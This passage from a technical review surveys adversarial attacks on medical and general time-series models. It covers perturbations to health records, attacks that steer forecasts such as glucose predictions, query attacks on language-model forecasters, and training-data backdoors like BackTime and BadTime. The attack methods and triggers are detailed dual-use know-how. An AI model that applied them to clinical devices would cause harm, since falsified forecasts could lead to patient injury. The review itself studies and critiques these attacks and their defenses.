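| Model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet, which uses the time between visits | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| Retain, a recurrent network | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| SAnD, a Transformer | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |

Random replacements succeeded about 1% of the time. The rates in the table are somewhat low because they are calculated over every test record, including those the model already got wrong. For HiTANet on heart failure, the success rate rose to 30.5% with 15 replacements.

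Ye and colleagues recommend Transformers, which process all visits at once, because SAnD, a Transformer-based model, resisted most attacks on the heart failure and dementia data. But on the kidney disease data, SAnD was easier to fool than the recurrent network, so the advantage may not hold for other diseases.

*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked survival models that estimate how long a patient has before developing acute kidney injury. A hospital could use such estimates to decide which patients need attention first. The attack could add, remove or replace diagnosis and drug codes. Each new code had to be closely related to an existing code and often appear alongside it in real records. The second condition excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are neighbors in the coding system but almost never occur in the same patient.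 The altered history also had to be at least 90% similar to the original, as scored by a separate network.

The researchers measured the damage with the concordance index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, the attack lowered the index from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08, so the models ranked more than 90% of pairs in the wrong order.

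To achieve this, the attacker must know which patients are truly urgent and be able to alter records across the whole group of 3,549. Much of the drop came from reversing the order between patients who developed a kidney injury and those who did not while under observation. Among patients with an injury, the index for two of the models fell only from about 0.55 to 0.46 and 0.41, but for the other two it still fell to about 0.06.

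The changes were not always subtle either. The diagnosis that the attack added most often, in 12.4% of cases, was a heart attack, which a doctor who knew the patient would probably recognize as false.

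## Attacks on forecasting models

An attack on a classifier either changes the predicted class or fails, whereas almost any change to a forecasting model's input shifts its numerical output slightly. The attacker therefore has to choose the direction and size of the shift, and researchers have to decide how large an error counts as a success. Most research on these questions uses electricity, traffic, weather and financial data rather than patients' recordings.

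### Goals and losses

Write x for the recent readings, f(x) for the forecast and δ for the perturbation. The attacker looks for a δ within the budget that does one of the following:

- **Raise the error.** Maximize the average of (f(x + δ) − y)², where y is the series from which the attacker measures the error.
- **Push the forecast up or down.** Maximize λ · f(x + δ), with λ = +1 for up and −1 for down. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, trace this loss to an attack on wind-power forecasts.
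- **Reach a chosen curve.** Minimize the average of (f(x + δ) − y′)², where y′ is the forecast the attacker wants.

To raise the error, the attacker would ideally set the target y to the true future, which is not yet known. Many attacks instead use the model's own forecast on the unaltered readings. The loss and its gradient are then zero at the start, so FGSM would change nothing and PGD has to begin from a small random perturbation.

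The direction of the error matters for a patient, because a glucose forecast that is too high can lead to an insulin overdose. Suppose the forecast is 150 mg/dL, the true value turns out to be 140, and the attacker can shift the forecast by 10. Raising it doubles the error to 20, while lowering it makes the forecast correct. An attack that only maximizes the error therefore tends to push the forecast further in the direction it was already wrong. An attacker who wants to cause an overdose needs one of the other two goals.

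Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the target curves in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* from the original forecast f(x), with the formula y′ = a · f(x) + c. The table applies their four shapes to a glucose forecast.

| Shape | Setting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | a above zero, c = 0 | With a = 1.2, a forecast of 100 becomes 120 |
| Flipping | a below zero, c = 0 | A predicted rise becomes a fall, if the data are distances from an average |
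| Drift | a = 1, c grows by b at each step | With b = 2, a forecast 12 steps ahead is 24 too high |
| Local offset | a = 1, c is nonzero only at chosen steps | A predicted low disappears and the rest stays the same |

The attack's budget limits both how many readings can be changed and how much each can change. By default, the attack alters the most recent readings, because those had the most influence on the forecast. The size limit is ε times the variance of the input. Variance is in squared units, so the limit depends on the unit of measurement unless the data have been rescaled. For glucose with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, an ε of 0.1 allows changes of up to 90 mg/dL. If the same readings were in mmol/L, the unit used in much of Europe, the limit would be equivalent to about 5 mg/dL.

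The researchers attacked six foundation models: TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS, Moirai, Chronos and TabPFN-TS. Foundation models learn from many kinds of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. Small perturbations could reverse a forecast's trend, add a drift or change the size of its swings. Sparse model structure and pretraining on several tasks seemed to make models more robust.

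### Matching a curve in time and frequency

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, also aim for a chosen curve, but they add a second loss that compares frequencies. A Fourier transform, written F here, splits a series into waves of different speeds. Feng and colleagues argue that forecasters learn slow patterns such as daily cycles well and neglect fast changes, so the attack should control both. They minimize

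(1 − α) · [size of δ + average of (f(x + δ) − y′)²] + α · [|F(x + δ) − F(x)| + |F(f(x + δ)) − F(y′)|]

The first bracket keeps the perturbation small and pulls the forecast toward the target. The second does the same for the frequencies, so it also discourages perturbations that add new rhythms to the input. α sets the balance between the two. The attack has white-box access and can change each normalized value by at most 0.25.

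The experiments tested PatchTST, a Transformer, and DLinear, a simple linear model, on six datasets. The table gives the average distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target curve, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Time loss only | Time and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature, hourly (ETTh1) | 0.420 | 0.359 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
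| Weather | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| Electricity use | 0.247 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 |

The frequency loss helped in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.001 to 0.016. Most of the gain over PGD came from optimizing the perturbation directly instead of following the signs of the gradient.

The choice of target makes these results hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues set the target 10% above the true future series, which a real attacker would not know. The target is also close to the true series, so much of the distance in the "no attack" column is ordinary forecast error. An attack can reduce that distance by making the forecast more accurate, which would not harm a patient or a power company.

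### When the forecast is a distribution

Some forecasters predict a range of possible futures. At each step, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, and the software draws a value from it and includes that value in the next input. Repeating the whole forecast thousands of times produces a set of possible futures. Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) were the first to attack such forecasters, in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*.

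The attacker chooses a statistic χ, a number calculated from each possible future, and a target t for its average. The attack then minimizes

size of δ + c · (distance between the average of χ and t)

and tries different values of c until the perturbation fits the budget. For glucose, χ could be the value an hour ahead. It could also be 1 if glucose falls below 70 at any point and 0 otherwise, in which case its average is the predicted probability of a low.

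The difficulty is the gradient. If the software draws new random values each time δ changes, the attacker can't easily separate the effect of δ from luck. Dang-Nhu and colleagues write each drawn value as

y = μ + η · σ

where μ and σ are the network's mean and standard deviation and η is a random number drawn beforehand. With η fixed, y changes smoothly with δ, so the attacker can compute a gradient for each future and average the results. An alternative, the score-function method, uses only how likely the network considers each future. It gave noisier gradients and needed larger perturbations. The first method doesn't work directly on a yes-or-no statistic like the probability of a low, because a tiny change in y almost never switches it from 0 to 1.

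One experiment used hourly electricity consumption from 370 households to attack a network that read 168 hours and forecast the next 24. The attacker tried to raise or lower the forecast for hour 18 by half. With a perturbation budget of 1.0, the forecast was at least 20% too low for 70% of the test series. If perturbations were measured relative to each reading, as the researchers did for stock prices, this budget would allow a change of about 7.7% to every one of the 168 readings. In their examples, the forecast stayed close to the original for the first few hours and then fell well below it, so a person who checked only the near-term forecast would have noticed little.

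On stock prices, a much smaller budget of 0.016 made a trading strategy lose money. This budget allows a change of 1.6% to one price or about 0.16% to each of 100 prices. The result shows how sensitive the network was, but the attacker used each stock's true future return to set its target. A manipulator who didn't know future returns would do worse.

### Changing a forecast through other series

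Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, asked whether an attacker can change the forecast for one series without touching that series. They attacked DeepVAR, a probabilistic model that forecasts ten related series together. The search minimizes

(average of χ − t)²

under three conditions. No value may change by more than η (here a fixed limit, not a random number), at most κ series may change, and the target series must stay as it is.

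Trying every combination of series would take too long. In the simpler version, the attacker perturbs all the series with PGD, then keeps only the perturbations to the κ non-target series with the largest total change. In the other version, the attacker trains a random generator of perturbations that leaves most series unchanged and alters at most κ on average, so a particular draw can exceed the limit.

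The table shows the forecast error on the target series, measured by a quantile loss that compares the predicted distribution with the true outcome. The electricity test had one target series and the traffic test had two.

| Limit κ | Electricity, largest changes kept | Electricity, random generator | Traffic, largest changes kept | Traffic, random generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
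| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| 9 | 0.828 | 1.032 | 0.464 | 0.408 |

On electricity data, altering one other series raised the error by 20%, and altering five of the nine roughly doubled it. The random generator tripled the error at the same limit. On traffic data, changing one or three series with the simpler attack slightly improved the forecast, probably because PGD had optimized the perturbations jointly and discarding most of them left a combination the search had never tested. Smoothing an ECG perturbation after the search, rather than during it, fails for the same reason.

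An attack built on a model of a single series did not help much either. The researchers used such a model to perturb one series and gave the result to DeepVAR. The error for the target rose from 0.288 to 0.322, compared with 0.390 when they built the perturbation on DeepVAR itself. (They also proved a robustness bound for smoothed forecasters.)

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) considers an attacker who falsifies satellite readings to mislead models such as GenCast, Google DeepMind's probabilistic weather forecaster. The attacker can't impose arbitrary values because weather services combine each satellite's readings with data from many other instruments, which can correct false readings. The attack therefore hides its changes within the normal noise of weather measurements. It assumes full knowledge of the model.

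### One reading in many windows

A forecasting model makes a new prediction each time a reading arrives. Its input window moves forward one step at a time, so the same reading appears in many successive inputs. Most attacks compute a separate perturbation for each window, which can require one reading to have several different values.

A very simple forecaster shows how much this matters. It predicts the next value by continuing half of the latest change:

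forecast = 1.5 × current value − 0.5 × previous value

Suppose the attacker wants the highest possible forecast and may change each reading by at most ε. For a single window, the best choice is to raise the current value by ε and lower the previous one by ε, which raises the forecast by 1.5ε + 0.5ε = 2ε. One step later, the raised value has become the previous one, and the attacker now needs it to be ε below its true value. If the attacker has already sent the raised value, they can't change it.

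The best consistent choice over a long series is to raise every reading by ε. Each forecast then rises by 1.5ε − 0.5ε = ε, half the 2ε possible for a single forecast. The table shows this for readings that rise by 2 at each step and an ε of 5.

| True readings | True forecast | Separate perturbation for each window | Forecast | One consistent series | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 102 | 103 | 95, 107 | 113 | 105, 107 | 108 |
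| 102, 104 | 105 | 97, 109 | 115 | 107, 109 | 110 |
| 104, 106 | 107 | 99, 111 | 117 | 109, 111 | 112 |

Every forecast in the fourth column is 10 too high, but the reading of 102 appears as 107 in the first row and 97 in the second. In the consistent series, each reading has the same false value wherever it appears, and the forecasts rise by only 5.

The attacker can do slightly better at the start, because lowering the first reading and raising the rest makes one forecast 2ε too high. The attacker can also spread this gain over several forecasts while keeping the series consistent, but the excess over ε then has to shrink toward zero. An attacker who doesn't care about the direction of the errors can make every forecast wrong by 2ε, alternately too high and too low, by raising and lowering alternate readings. These errors would partly cancel in an insulin pump, and the zigzag would be easy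 to see in the readings.

### Giving each reading a single false value

Su and colleagues required the attack to change each reading by the same amount, p, in every window that contains it, with p limited to 10% of the reading. To choose p, the attacker adds up the losses of all those windows and follows the gradient of the sum. In the simple example, raising a reading raises one forecast by 1.5 times the change and lowers the next by 0.5 times. The total is positive, so the attacker raises every reading, which is the correct choice. The full method repeats this in ten small steps and carries over part of each step's direction to the next.

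One study tested its attack on four forecasters that read 96 values and predict the next 96. With white-box access, the attack raised the mean squared error by an average of 10.9% on electrical transformer temperatures, 25.7% on electricity use and 9.5% on road traffic. Older attacks can give the same reading conflicting values, so for comparison the study adapted them by picking one value per reading at random. The best of these adapted attacks raised the error by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1% on the same three datasets, respectively.

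The older attacks look far stronger without the consistency condition, which prevents an attacker from giving each window its own perturbation. On the traffic data, FGSM raised the error of a network called TimesNet by 86% without the condition and by 3.8% with it. Most other gradient-based attacks raised the error by 60% to 105% without the condition, compared with 15.5% for the consistent method. Much of the damage reported for earlier attacks on forecasters may therefore depend on perturbing each window separately, which someone tampering with a sensor cannot do.

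An attacker still could not carry out the consistent attack in real time, because the perturbation for each reading depends on every later window that contains it and on the true values those windows should predict. With 96 hourly values as input and 96 as output, the attack needs readings from up to 191 hours ahead, or about eight days. The method measures how far a consistent series could mislead a model, but a real-time attacker would have to guess the future readings.

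### Attacking while the data arrive

In *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has white-box access to a network that predicts one step ahead, but sees only a rolling buffer of recent readings and no future ones. The attacker aims to alter fewer than 10% of the time steps, so it must choose the best moments to attack.

The attack decides when to alter the input using a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next value with a set probability. At each step, it compares the interval's width with recent widths. If the width is among the largest 10% or so, the attack applies FGSM or a repeated-step version of it; otherwise it leaves the input unchanged. Because the threshold moves with the data, the attack alters inputs at roughly the same rate in calm and busy periods.

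A wide interval means that the forecast of the next value is uncertain, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe it as a sign of high confidence. The attack therefore strikes when the forecast is least certain, which in their data was often during peaks in demand.

The two test datasets contain minute-by-minute electricity use, one from a single household and one from 25 homes in the Austin area. At similar attack rates, the error was up to 2.17 times that of an attack without this selection on the first dataset and up to 2.42 times on the second. The researchers measured error only at the attacked steps, which were also the hardest to predict. The error there would have been larger even without an attack, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the steps.

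The INTARG paper also does not specify whether an altered reading keeps its false value in later windows. INTARG may therefore break the consistency condition, although it does not need to know future readings, whereas the method of Su and colleagues is consistent but needs them. An attack on a live sensor would have to keep altered readings consistent without knowing future ones.

### Forecasters that an attacker can only query

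Companies often offer large forecasting models as online services, so an attacker has only black-box access. Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks that use only queries. One estimates the gradient from many trials, each of which changes a single reading slightly and measures the effect on the forecast. The other tries a random change, keeps it if the attack improves, and otherwise tries the opposite change.

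Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked three kinds of forecaster in this way. TimeGPT is a large model trained from scratch on time series. LLMTime writes the readings as text and has a general language model continue the numbers. The researchers tested it with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa 2 and Mistral, all now several generations old. Time-LLM adapts a language model, here GPT-2, with a small amount of training on each dataset.

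The attack tries to turn the forecast into random noise with the same average and spread as the input. The attacker queries the model with the original series and again with a small random signal θ added, then compares how far the two forecasts are from the noise target. The estimated gradient is the difference between these distances divided by θ, and each reading is shifted by the full budget according to the sign of its gradient. Since the difference is the same for every reading, the perturbation always follows the sign pattern of θ or its opposite, and the two queries only determine which. As printed, the formula also moves the forecast away from the target, although the stated aim is to move it closer, so it probably contains a sign error.

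Each model read 96 values and predicted the next 48. The perturbation was 2% of the dataset's average value. The table gives the mean squared error without interference, with random noise of the same strength, and under attack. The last column shows results for iTransformer, a smaller network trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | TimeGPT | LLMTime with GPT-4 | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature (ETTh1) | 0.059 / 0.059 / 0.060 | 0.071 / 0.076 / 0.083 | 0.071 / 0.072 / 0.075 |
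| Transformer temperature (ETTh2) | 0.161 / 0.160 / 0.171 | 0.155 / 0.175 / 0.201 | 0.171 / 0.181 / 0.179 |
| Istanbul traffic | 1.890 / 1.848 / 1.918 | 0.805 / 0.883 / 1.417 | 1.081 / 1.103 / 1.097 |
| Weather | 0.004 / 0.004 / 0.006 | 0.004 / 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.005 / 0.006 / 0.006 |
| Exchange rates | 0.256 / 0.329 / 0.578 | 0.040 / 0.046 / 0.068 | 0.034 / 0.044 / 0.049 |

The attack's effect varied widely. It more than doubled TimeGPT's error on exchange rates but barely changed its error on the first transformer dataset. It raised GPT-4's error on traffic by 76%, compared with 10% for random noise. Exchange rates usually move by much less than 2% a day, so a 2% change can hide several days of real movement. This may be why even random noise noticeably increased the error on exchange rates.

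Liu and colleagues conclude that language-model forecasters are less robust than smaller networks. This holds for GPT-4 on most datasets, but TimeGPT was more robust than iTransformer on the first transformer dataset. In a few cases, including Time-LLM on that same dataset, random noise did more damage than the attack. This is not surprising, since the attack used only two queries per perturbation, and more queries might make it stronger.

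### What carries over to patients

These studies use little patient data, even when they label datasets as health data. Feng and colleagues list four datasets of electrical transformer temperatures under "Health". Zhang and colleagues include healthcare data, but in forecasting this can mean counts of cases or admissions rather than one person's readings. The attacks on glucose forecasters still come closest to tests on individual patients.

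The consistency condition applies to patient data when the attacker controls the sensor or its radio link. The dosing network that Kashyap and colleagues studied reads 37 glucose values, so each value appears in 37 successive inputs, and a false one stays in the phone's history. An attacker inside the forecasting software could change each input window separately, so the condition would not apply. Clinical models probably also rely heavily on the latest readings, as other forecasting models do, since Sun and colleagues found that most of their changes to intensive-care records fell in the last few hours.

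Perturbation budgets set as a percentage do not transfer well between clinical signals. For an average glucose of 150 mg/dL, 2% is 3 mg/dL and 10% is 15 mg/dL, both within the usual accuracy limits of a continuous glucose monitor. Lowering a blood oxygen reading of 97% by a tenth gives about 87%, which would set off an alarm. An ECG or EEG swings around zero, so a budget of 10% of each value allows almost no change where the signal crosses zero.

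Average errors are also a poor guide to harm. A 10.9% rise in mean squared error raises the typical error by about 5%. For the glucose forecaster that Elnawawy and colleagues attacked, the typical error would go from 18.3 to about 19.3 mg/dL, which few patients would notice. But moving one forecast from 75 to 65 mg/dL could make a safe glucose level look low, while moving another from 160 to 170 would change little. Tests on patients would need to count forecasts pushed across a clinical threshold, over the 30 or 60 minutes that diabetes apps predict rather than 96 steps.

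The largest difference between clinical and general forecasting is that a clinical forecast can change the patient's later measurements. In a stored dataset of electricity use, the later values stay the same whatever the model predicts. In automated insulin delivery, a falsely high forecast can lead to extra insulin, which lowers the patient's true glucose. To keep the false series high and steady, the attacker then has to add more at each step, so a perturbation that starts within a small budget may soon exceed it. None of the general forecasting attacks accounts for this feedback.

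## Poisoned training data and backdoors

An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data may never see the model, whereas many evasion attacks need the model's parameters. The experiments described here date from 2020 to 2026, and all used stored research data.

### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor takes four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a short pulse, and the answer it should produce.
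2. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training recordings and labels them with that answer.
3. The owner trains a model on the data in the usual way.
4. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a new recording, and the model gives the chosen answer.

Suppose an ECG detector calculates

score = 2 × irregularity − 3 + w × pulse

and reports atrial fibrillation when the score is above zero. The pulse value is 1 if the recording contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and training sets the weight w. A patient with atrial fibrillation has an irregularity of 3 and scores 3. The attacker adds the pulse to a few such recordings and labels them normal. To fit those labels, training must push w below −3, for example to −5. The same patient then scores −2 whenever the pulse is present, and the detector reports a normal rhythm. The clean recordings do not counteract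 this, because their pulse value is zero and w has no effect on their scores.

An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor because, without the trigger, the poisoned detector gives exactly the same scores as a clean one. Testing on held-out recordings from the poisoned collection doesn't help, because the model reproduces the false labels and the test counts them as correct. Unlike this detector, real networks have no separate input for the trigger pulse, so poisoning can also affect their scores on clean recordings. Researchers therefore report both performance on clean inputs and the attack's success on triggered ones.

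Early backdoor experiments covered ECGs and electronic health records. *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a trigger that makes an ECG classifier label arrhythmias as normal. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021), poisoning 5% of the training records produced a trigger that worked 97% of the time.

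### Narrow pulses in EEG recordings

In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Lubin Meng, Dongrui Wu and others used a train of narrow pulses as the trigger because ordinary interference also produces such pulses. They added the pulses to one person's trials and labeled all of those trials with the attacker's class. They then trained the classifier on a mix of about one poisoned trial for every ten clean trials from other people, and tested it on a new person.

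The table shows results for the EEGNet network with pulses of medium height. Attack success is the share of triggered trials from other classes that the network assigned to the attacker's target class.

| Task | Clean accuracy, clean training | Clean accuracy, poisoned training | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related negativity | 65.5% | 65.5% | 5.2% | 76.8% |
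| Motor imagery | 63.0% | 61.7% | 2.3% | 56.3% |
| P300 | 66.7% | 66.4% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

For motor imagery, even the medium pulse was as tall as the signal's standard deviation. On the P300 task, the attack with the weakest pulses succeeded only 6% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean trials to 56%, so an accuracy test could have revealed it. The network probably could not distinguish the falsely labeled trials from ordinary ones, so the false labels damaged its general performance.

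The attacker does not have to align the trigger with the start of a trial, as Zhang and colleagues had to with their template against a P300 speller. The pulses repeat five times a second, so a one-second trial contains about five of them wherever it begins, and only their position within each fifth of a second varies. A further test shifted the pulses by a random amount in each poisoned trial, so the classifier could not link the attacker's class to one fixed position. The attack still succeeded far more often than it did against a classifier trained on clean data. *Active Poisoning* (2024) uses random shifts for the same reason.

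The attacker can also use the same pulses for every trial and electrode, so Wu and colleagues called this pulse attack the most practical attack on brain-computer interfaces up to 2021. The filter-based backdoor of Meng and colleagues, by contrast, requires control of the preprocessing software. The pulse experiments added the trigger to stored recordings, though, and the researchers left a hardware test for later.

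Bagley and colleagues describe a later EEG backdoor that keeps the correct labels and alters only the signal's frequencies, so a search for mislabeled recordings would miss it. They also warn that backdoors could spread through large pretrained EEG models that developers download and adapt.

### Writing the target into the series

Forecasting models don't need separate labels, because they learn to predict each stretch of data from the stretch before it. An attacker can therefore write both the trigger and the values the model should predict after it into the training series. *BackTime* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the first such backdoor attack on models that forecast several related series.

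In this threat model, the attacker can alter part of the training data but does not know which model the owner will train. Later, the attacker can add a trigger to the live input, using only the readings available at that moment. The attacker wants the model to forecast normally without the trigger and to follow a chosen target pattern when the trigger is present.

The forecasting models read 12 time steps and predict the next 12. The trigger covers four steps, and the target pattern replaces the seven steps after it, so the attack changes 11 steps at each poisoned time point. It poisons 3% of the time points in 30% of the variables. If the changed stretches don't overlap, that alters about a third of the steps in those variables and a tenth of all the training values.

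Finding a good trigger is a two-level problem, because the trigger changes the training data and therefore the model it has to fool. In simplified form, the attacker chooses the trigger g that minimizes

average of β · (f(x_g; θ*) − p)²

where θ* is the set of parameters that gives the lowest ordinary forecast error on the data poisoned with g. Here x_g is an input containing the trigger, f is the forecaster and p is the data the model should predict, including the target pattern. The weight β is zero unless the input window contains the whole trigger. Otherwise it equals the share of the target pattern that falls within the forecast.

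An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate trigger. Lin and colleagues instead alternate between two steps. They update a surrogate model on the poisoned data, then hold it fixed while they improve a second network that generates triggers. They insert the triggers where a clean model forecasts worst, because those points proved easiest to poison.

The table gives the mean absolute error averaged over three forecasters. The last three columns measure the distance from the attacker's pattern, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

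| Dataset | Clean error, clean training | Clean error, BackTime | Distance, clean training | Distance, random trigger | Distance, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| Transformer temperature (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

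On three of these four datasets, a fixed random trigger achieved at least three quarters of BackTime's effect. Much of the danger therefore comes from poisoning the data at all, and the two-level search adds less. The clean error on weather data fell by a third after poisoning. The attack is unlikely to have improved the model, so the drop suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

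In BackTime, the target pattern begins immediately after the trigger in every poisoned variable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, encode the intended position in the trigger, so the pattern can start later and at a different time in each variable. Their forecasts also cover only 12 steps. With a CGM reading every five minutes, that is one hour, which is as far ahead as diabetes apps usually forecast. Neither attack was tested on patient data.

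### From 12 steps to 720

*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended backdoors to forecasts of 96 to 720 steps. Long forecasts are harder to attack because the influence of a short trigger fades over hundreds of steps and the target pattern makes up a tiny part of what the model learns.

To make the trigger's influence last, BadTime splits it among the variables that most affect the target variable. It places each piece at the delay where that variable's correlation with the target is strongest. The pieces start as real segments of the data, and the attack then alternately optimizes the pieces and the model. Some of the poisoned windows already resemble the target pattern, while others are very different from it. The very different windows force the model to rely on the trigger, because nothing else in them predicts the pattern.

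The second problem is one of averaging. In one dataset with seven variables, the target pattern covers 52 of the 96 forecast steps in one variable. That is 52 of 672 output values, or about 8% of a poisoned window. If a tenth of the windows are poisoned, the pattern accounts for less than 1% of an ordinary training loss. BadTime instead minimizes

α₁ · L_clean + α₂ · L_target + α₃ · L_other

L_clean is the error on clean windows, L_target is the error on the target variable in poisoned windows, and L_other is the error on the other variables in those windows. Each error is averaged separately, so the attacker can raise α₂ to make the model learn the pattern no matter how rarely it appears.

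The table shows results for the TimesNet network on hourly electrical transformer data. Errors are calculated on normalized data, and attacked error is again the distance from the attacker's target.

| Forecast length | Clean error: no attack / BackTime / BadTime | Attacked error: no attack / BackTime / BadTime |
|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.424 / 0.448 / 0.435 | 0.781 / 0.750 / 0.336 |
| 192 steps | 0.464 / 0.474 / 0.459 | 0.848 / 0.768 / 0.465 |
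| 336 steps | 0.470 / 0.512 / 0.474 | 0.904 / 0.781 / 0.467 |
| 720 steps | 0.493 / 0.510 / 0.508 | 0.960 / 0.857 / 0.505 |

Across seven datasets and six models, BadTime lowered the average attacked error from BackTime's 0.673 to 0.288, while the average clean error rose by less than 1% compared with clean training. The target pattern covers only the first 55% of each forecast, or 396 of the 720 steps in the longest test, and the attack leaves the remaining target values unchanged.

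The comparison also favors BadTime because its attacker has more access. BackTime's attacker only supplies data, whereas BadTime's trains the model on the owner's behalf and can change the loss. When Xiang and colleagues replaced their special loss with an ordinary one, the attacked error at 96 steps rose from 0.312 to 0.561 (both averaged over three runs), compared with 0.750 for BackTime. More than half of BadTime's advantage therefore depended on changing the loss. BadTime also poisons 10% of the training windows by default, although it still worked with 1%.

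### Why the owner may not find it

*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 backdoor defenses from classification and tested them on forecasters. Filters that discard suspicious training windows barely helped, because most variables in a poisoned window are clean and outweigh the poisoned ones in the check. Other defenses look for examples that a model learns unusually fast, but the forecasters soon fitted poisoned and clean windows about equally well. The defenses that helped somewhat needed data known to be clean.

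Nguyen and colleagues' method assesses each variable separately and trains first on the parts it rates most reliable. Against BackTime on the PEMS03 traffic data, it raised the distance from the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, compared with 22.4 for the best alternative. Error on clean inputs rose only from 17.6 to 18.0.

An owner can also retrain a suspect model on clean data. In tests by Xiang and colleagues on three datasets, retraining with half the original training data removed 86% to 95% of BadTime's effect, but retraining with a twentieth of the data removed only 18% to 52%. An owner who outsourced the training to save computing time would have to repeat much of the work.

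### Where hospital data could be poisoned

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) applies earlier security research to health care. It analyzes eight hypothetical scenarios and reports no attack in progress. Karolinska Institutet's interview about the paper, *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), makes the same point.

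Training data can come from hundreds of places, including hospitals, clinics, laboratories and home monitoring devices. Abtahi considers insiders the most likely attackers, because technicians, documentation staff, data analysts and research coordinators can add or edit records as part of their jobs. Other scenarios involve a compromised hospital in a shared training project, or a vendor whose poisoned model many hospitals adapt. In another, hundreds of fake patients recite scripted symptoms to software that writes clinical notes. Abtahi rates confidence in that scenario as low because it has no precedent.

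In the earlier studies that Abtahi reviewed, 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough for an attack, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. Abtahi argues that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data, so a larger training set would not weaken the attack. In one example, 250 poisoned samples from one of 50 hospitals make up only 0.025% of a million shared samples. They are easier to find among that hospital's own 20,000 samples, where their share is 1.25%.

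These numbers come from language models, image classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents, not from clinical time series. The EEG experiments suggest a similar range. On the P300 task, poisoning 1% of the trials, about 58, gave an average success rate of 80%. On the other two tasks, it took 6%, or roughly 100 to 130 trials, to reach 60%. But these training sets held only a few thousand trials, and the researchers did not test whether the same number would be enough in a much larger set.

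Abtahi estimates, from expert judgment rather than observed cases, that a hospital would often need 6 to 12 months to notice a poisoned model. Privacy law can slow detection, because finding a coordinated attack may require comparing many patients' records. Abtahi also notes that US and European device rules do not specifically require tests for poisoning.

The difficulty of poisoning clinical time series depends on where the labels come from. When a cardiologist labels the ECGs used to train a classifier, an attacker who controls only the recorder cannot choose the labels. A glucose forecaster is trained to predict later readings from the same sensor, so an attacker who controls that sensor for long enough can insert both the trigger and the false readings that follow it.

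## How stealth is defined and tested

How an attacker hides a perturbation depends on how the recording is checked. A clinician looks at the shape of a trace, for example, while a noise filter alters the signal without evaluating it. The table lists four checks and the constraints researchers place on perturbations to get past each one.

| Check | What gives the attack away or stops it | Constraint on the perturbation |
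|---|---|---|
| Clinician reading the trace | Shapes that no heart produces | Small L-infinity or L2 budget, smoothness, time warping, Wasserstein distance |
| Noise filter | Frequencies outside the range the filter keeps | Only frequencies that survive the filter |
| Anomaly detector | Recordings unlike those it learned from | Closeness to ordinary recordings of the true class |
| Plausibility check | Values or combinations the body cannot produce | Physiological limits |

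An attack can pass one stealth check and fail another. The square waves that PGD produces stay well within physiological limits, but clinicians in Han and colleagues' study spotted nearly all of them. An attacker altering live sensor data must also give each reading the same value in every input window that includes it, a condition that Su and colleagues found missing from earlier forecasting attacks.

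### Why a small delay looks like a large change

L-infinity and L2 budgets compare each sample with the one at the same position in the original. Suppose a heartbeat is recorded as seven samples: 0, 0, 1, 5, 1, 0, 0. If the recorder starts one sample earlier, the same beat appears as 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 1, 0. The samples now differ by up to 4, and the L2 distance is √34, or about 5.8. At 300 samples a second, the shift is about 3 milliseconds, which nobody would see.

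Dynamic time warping allows for such delays. It matches each sample in one series with one or more samples in the other, keeping them in order, and adds up the differences. The distance is the smallest total that any matching gives. A computer finds it by filling in a table, one cell at a time:

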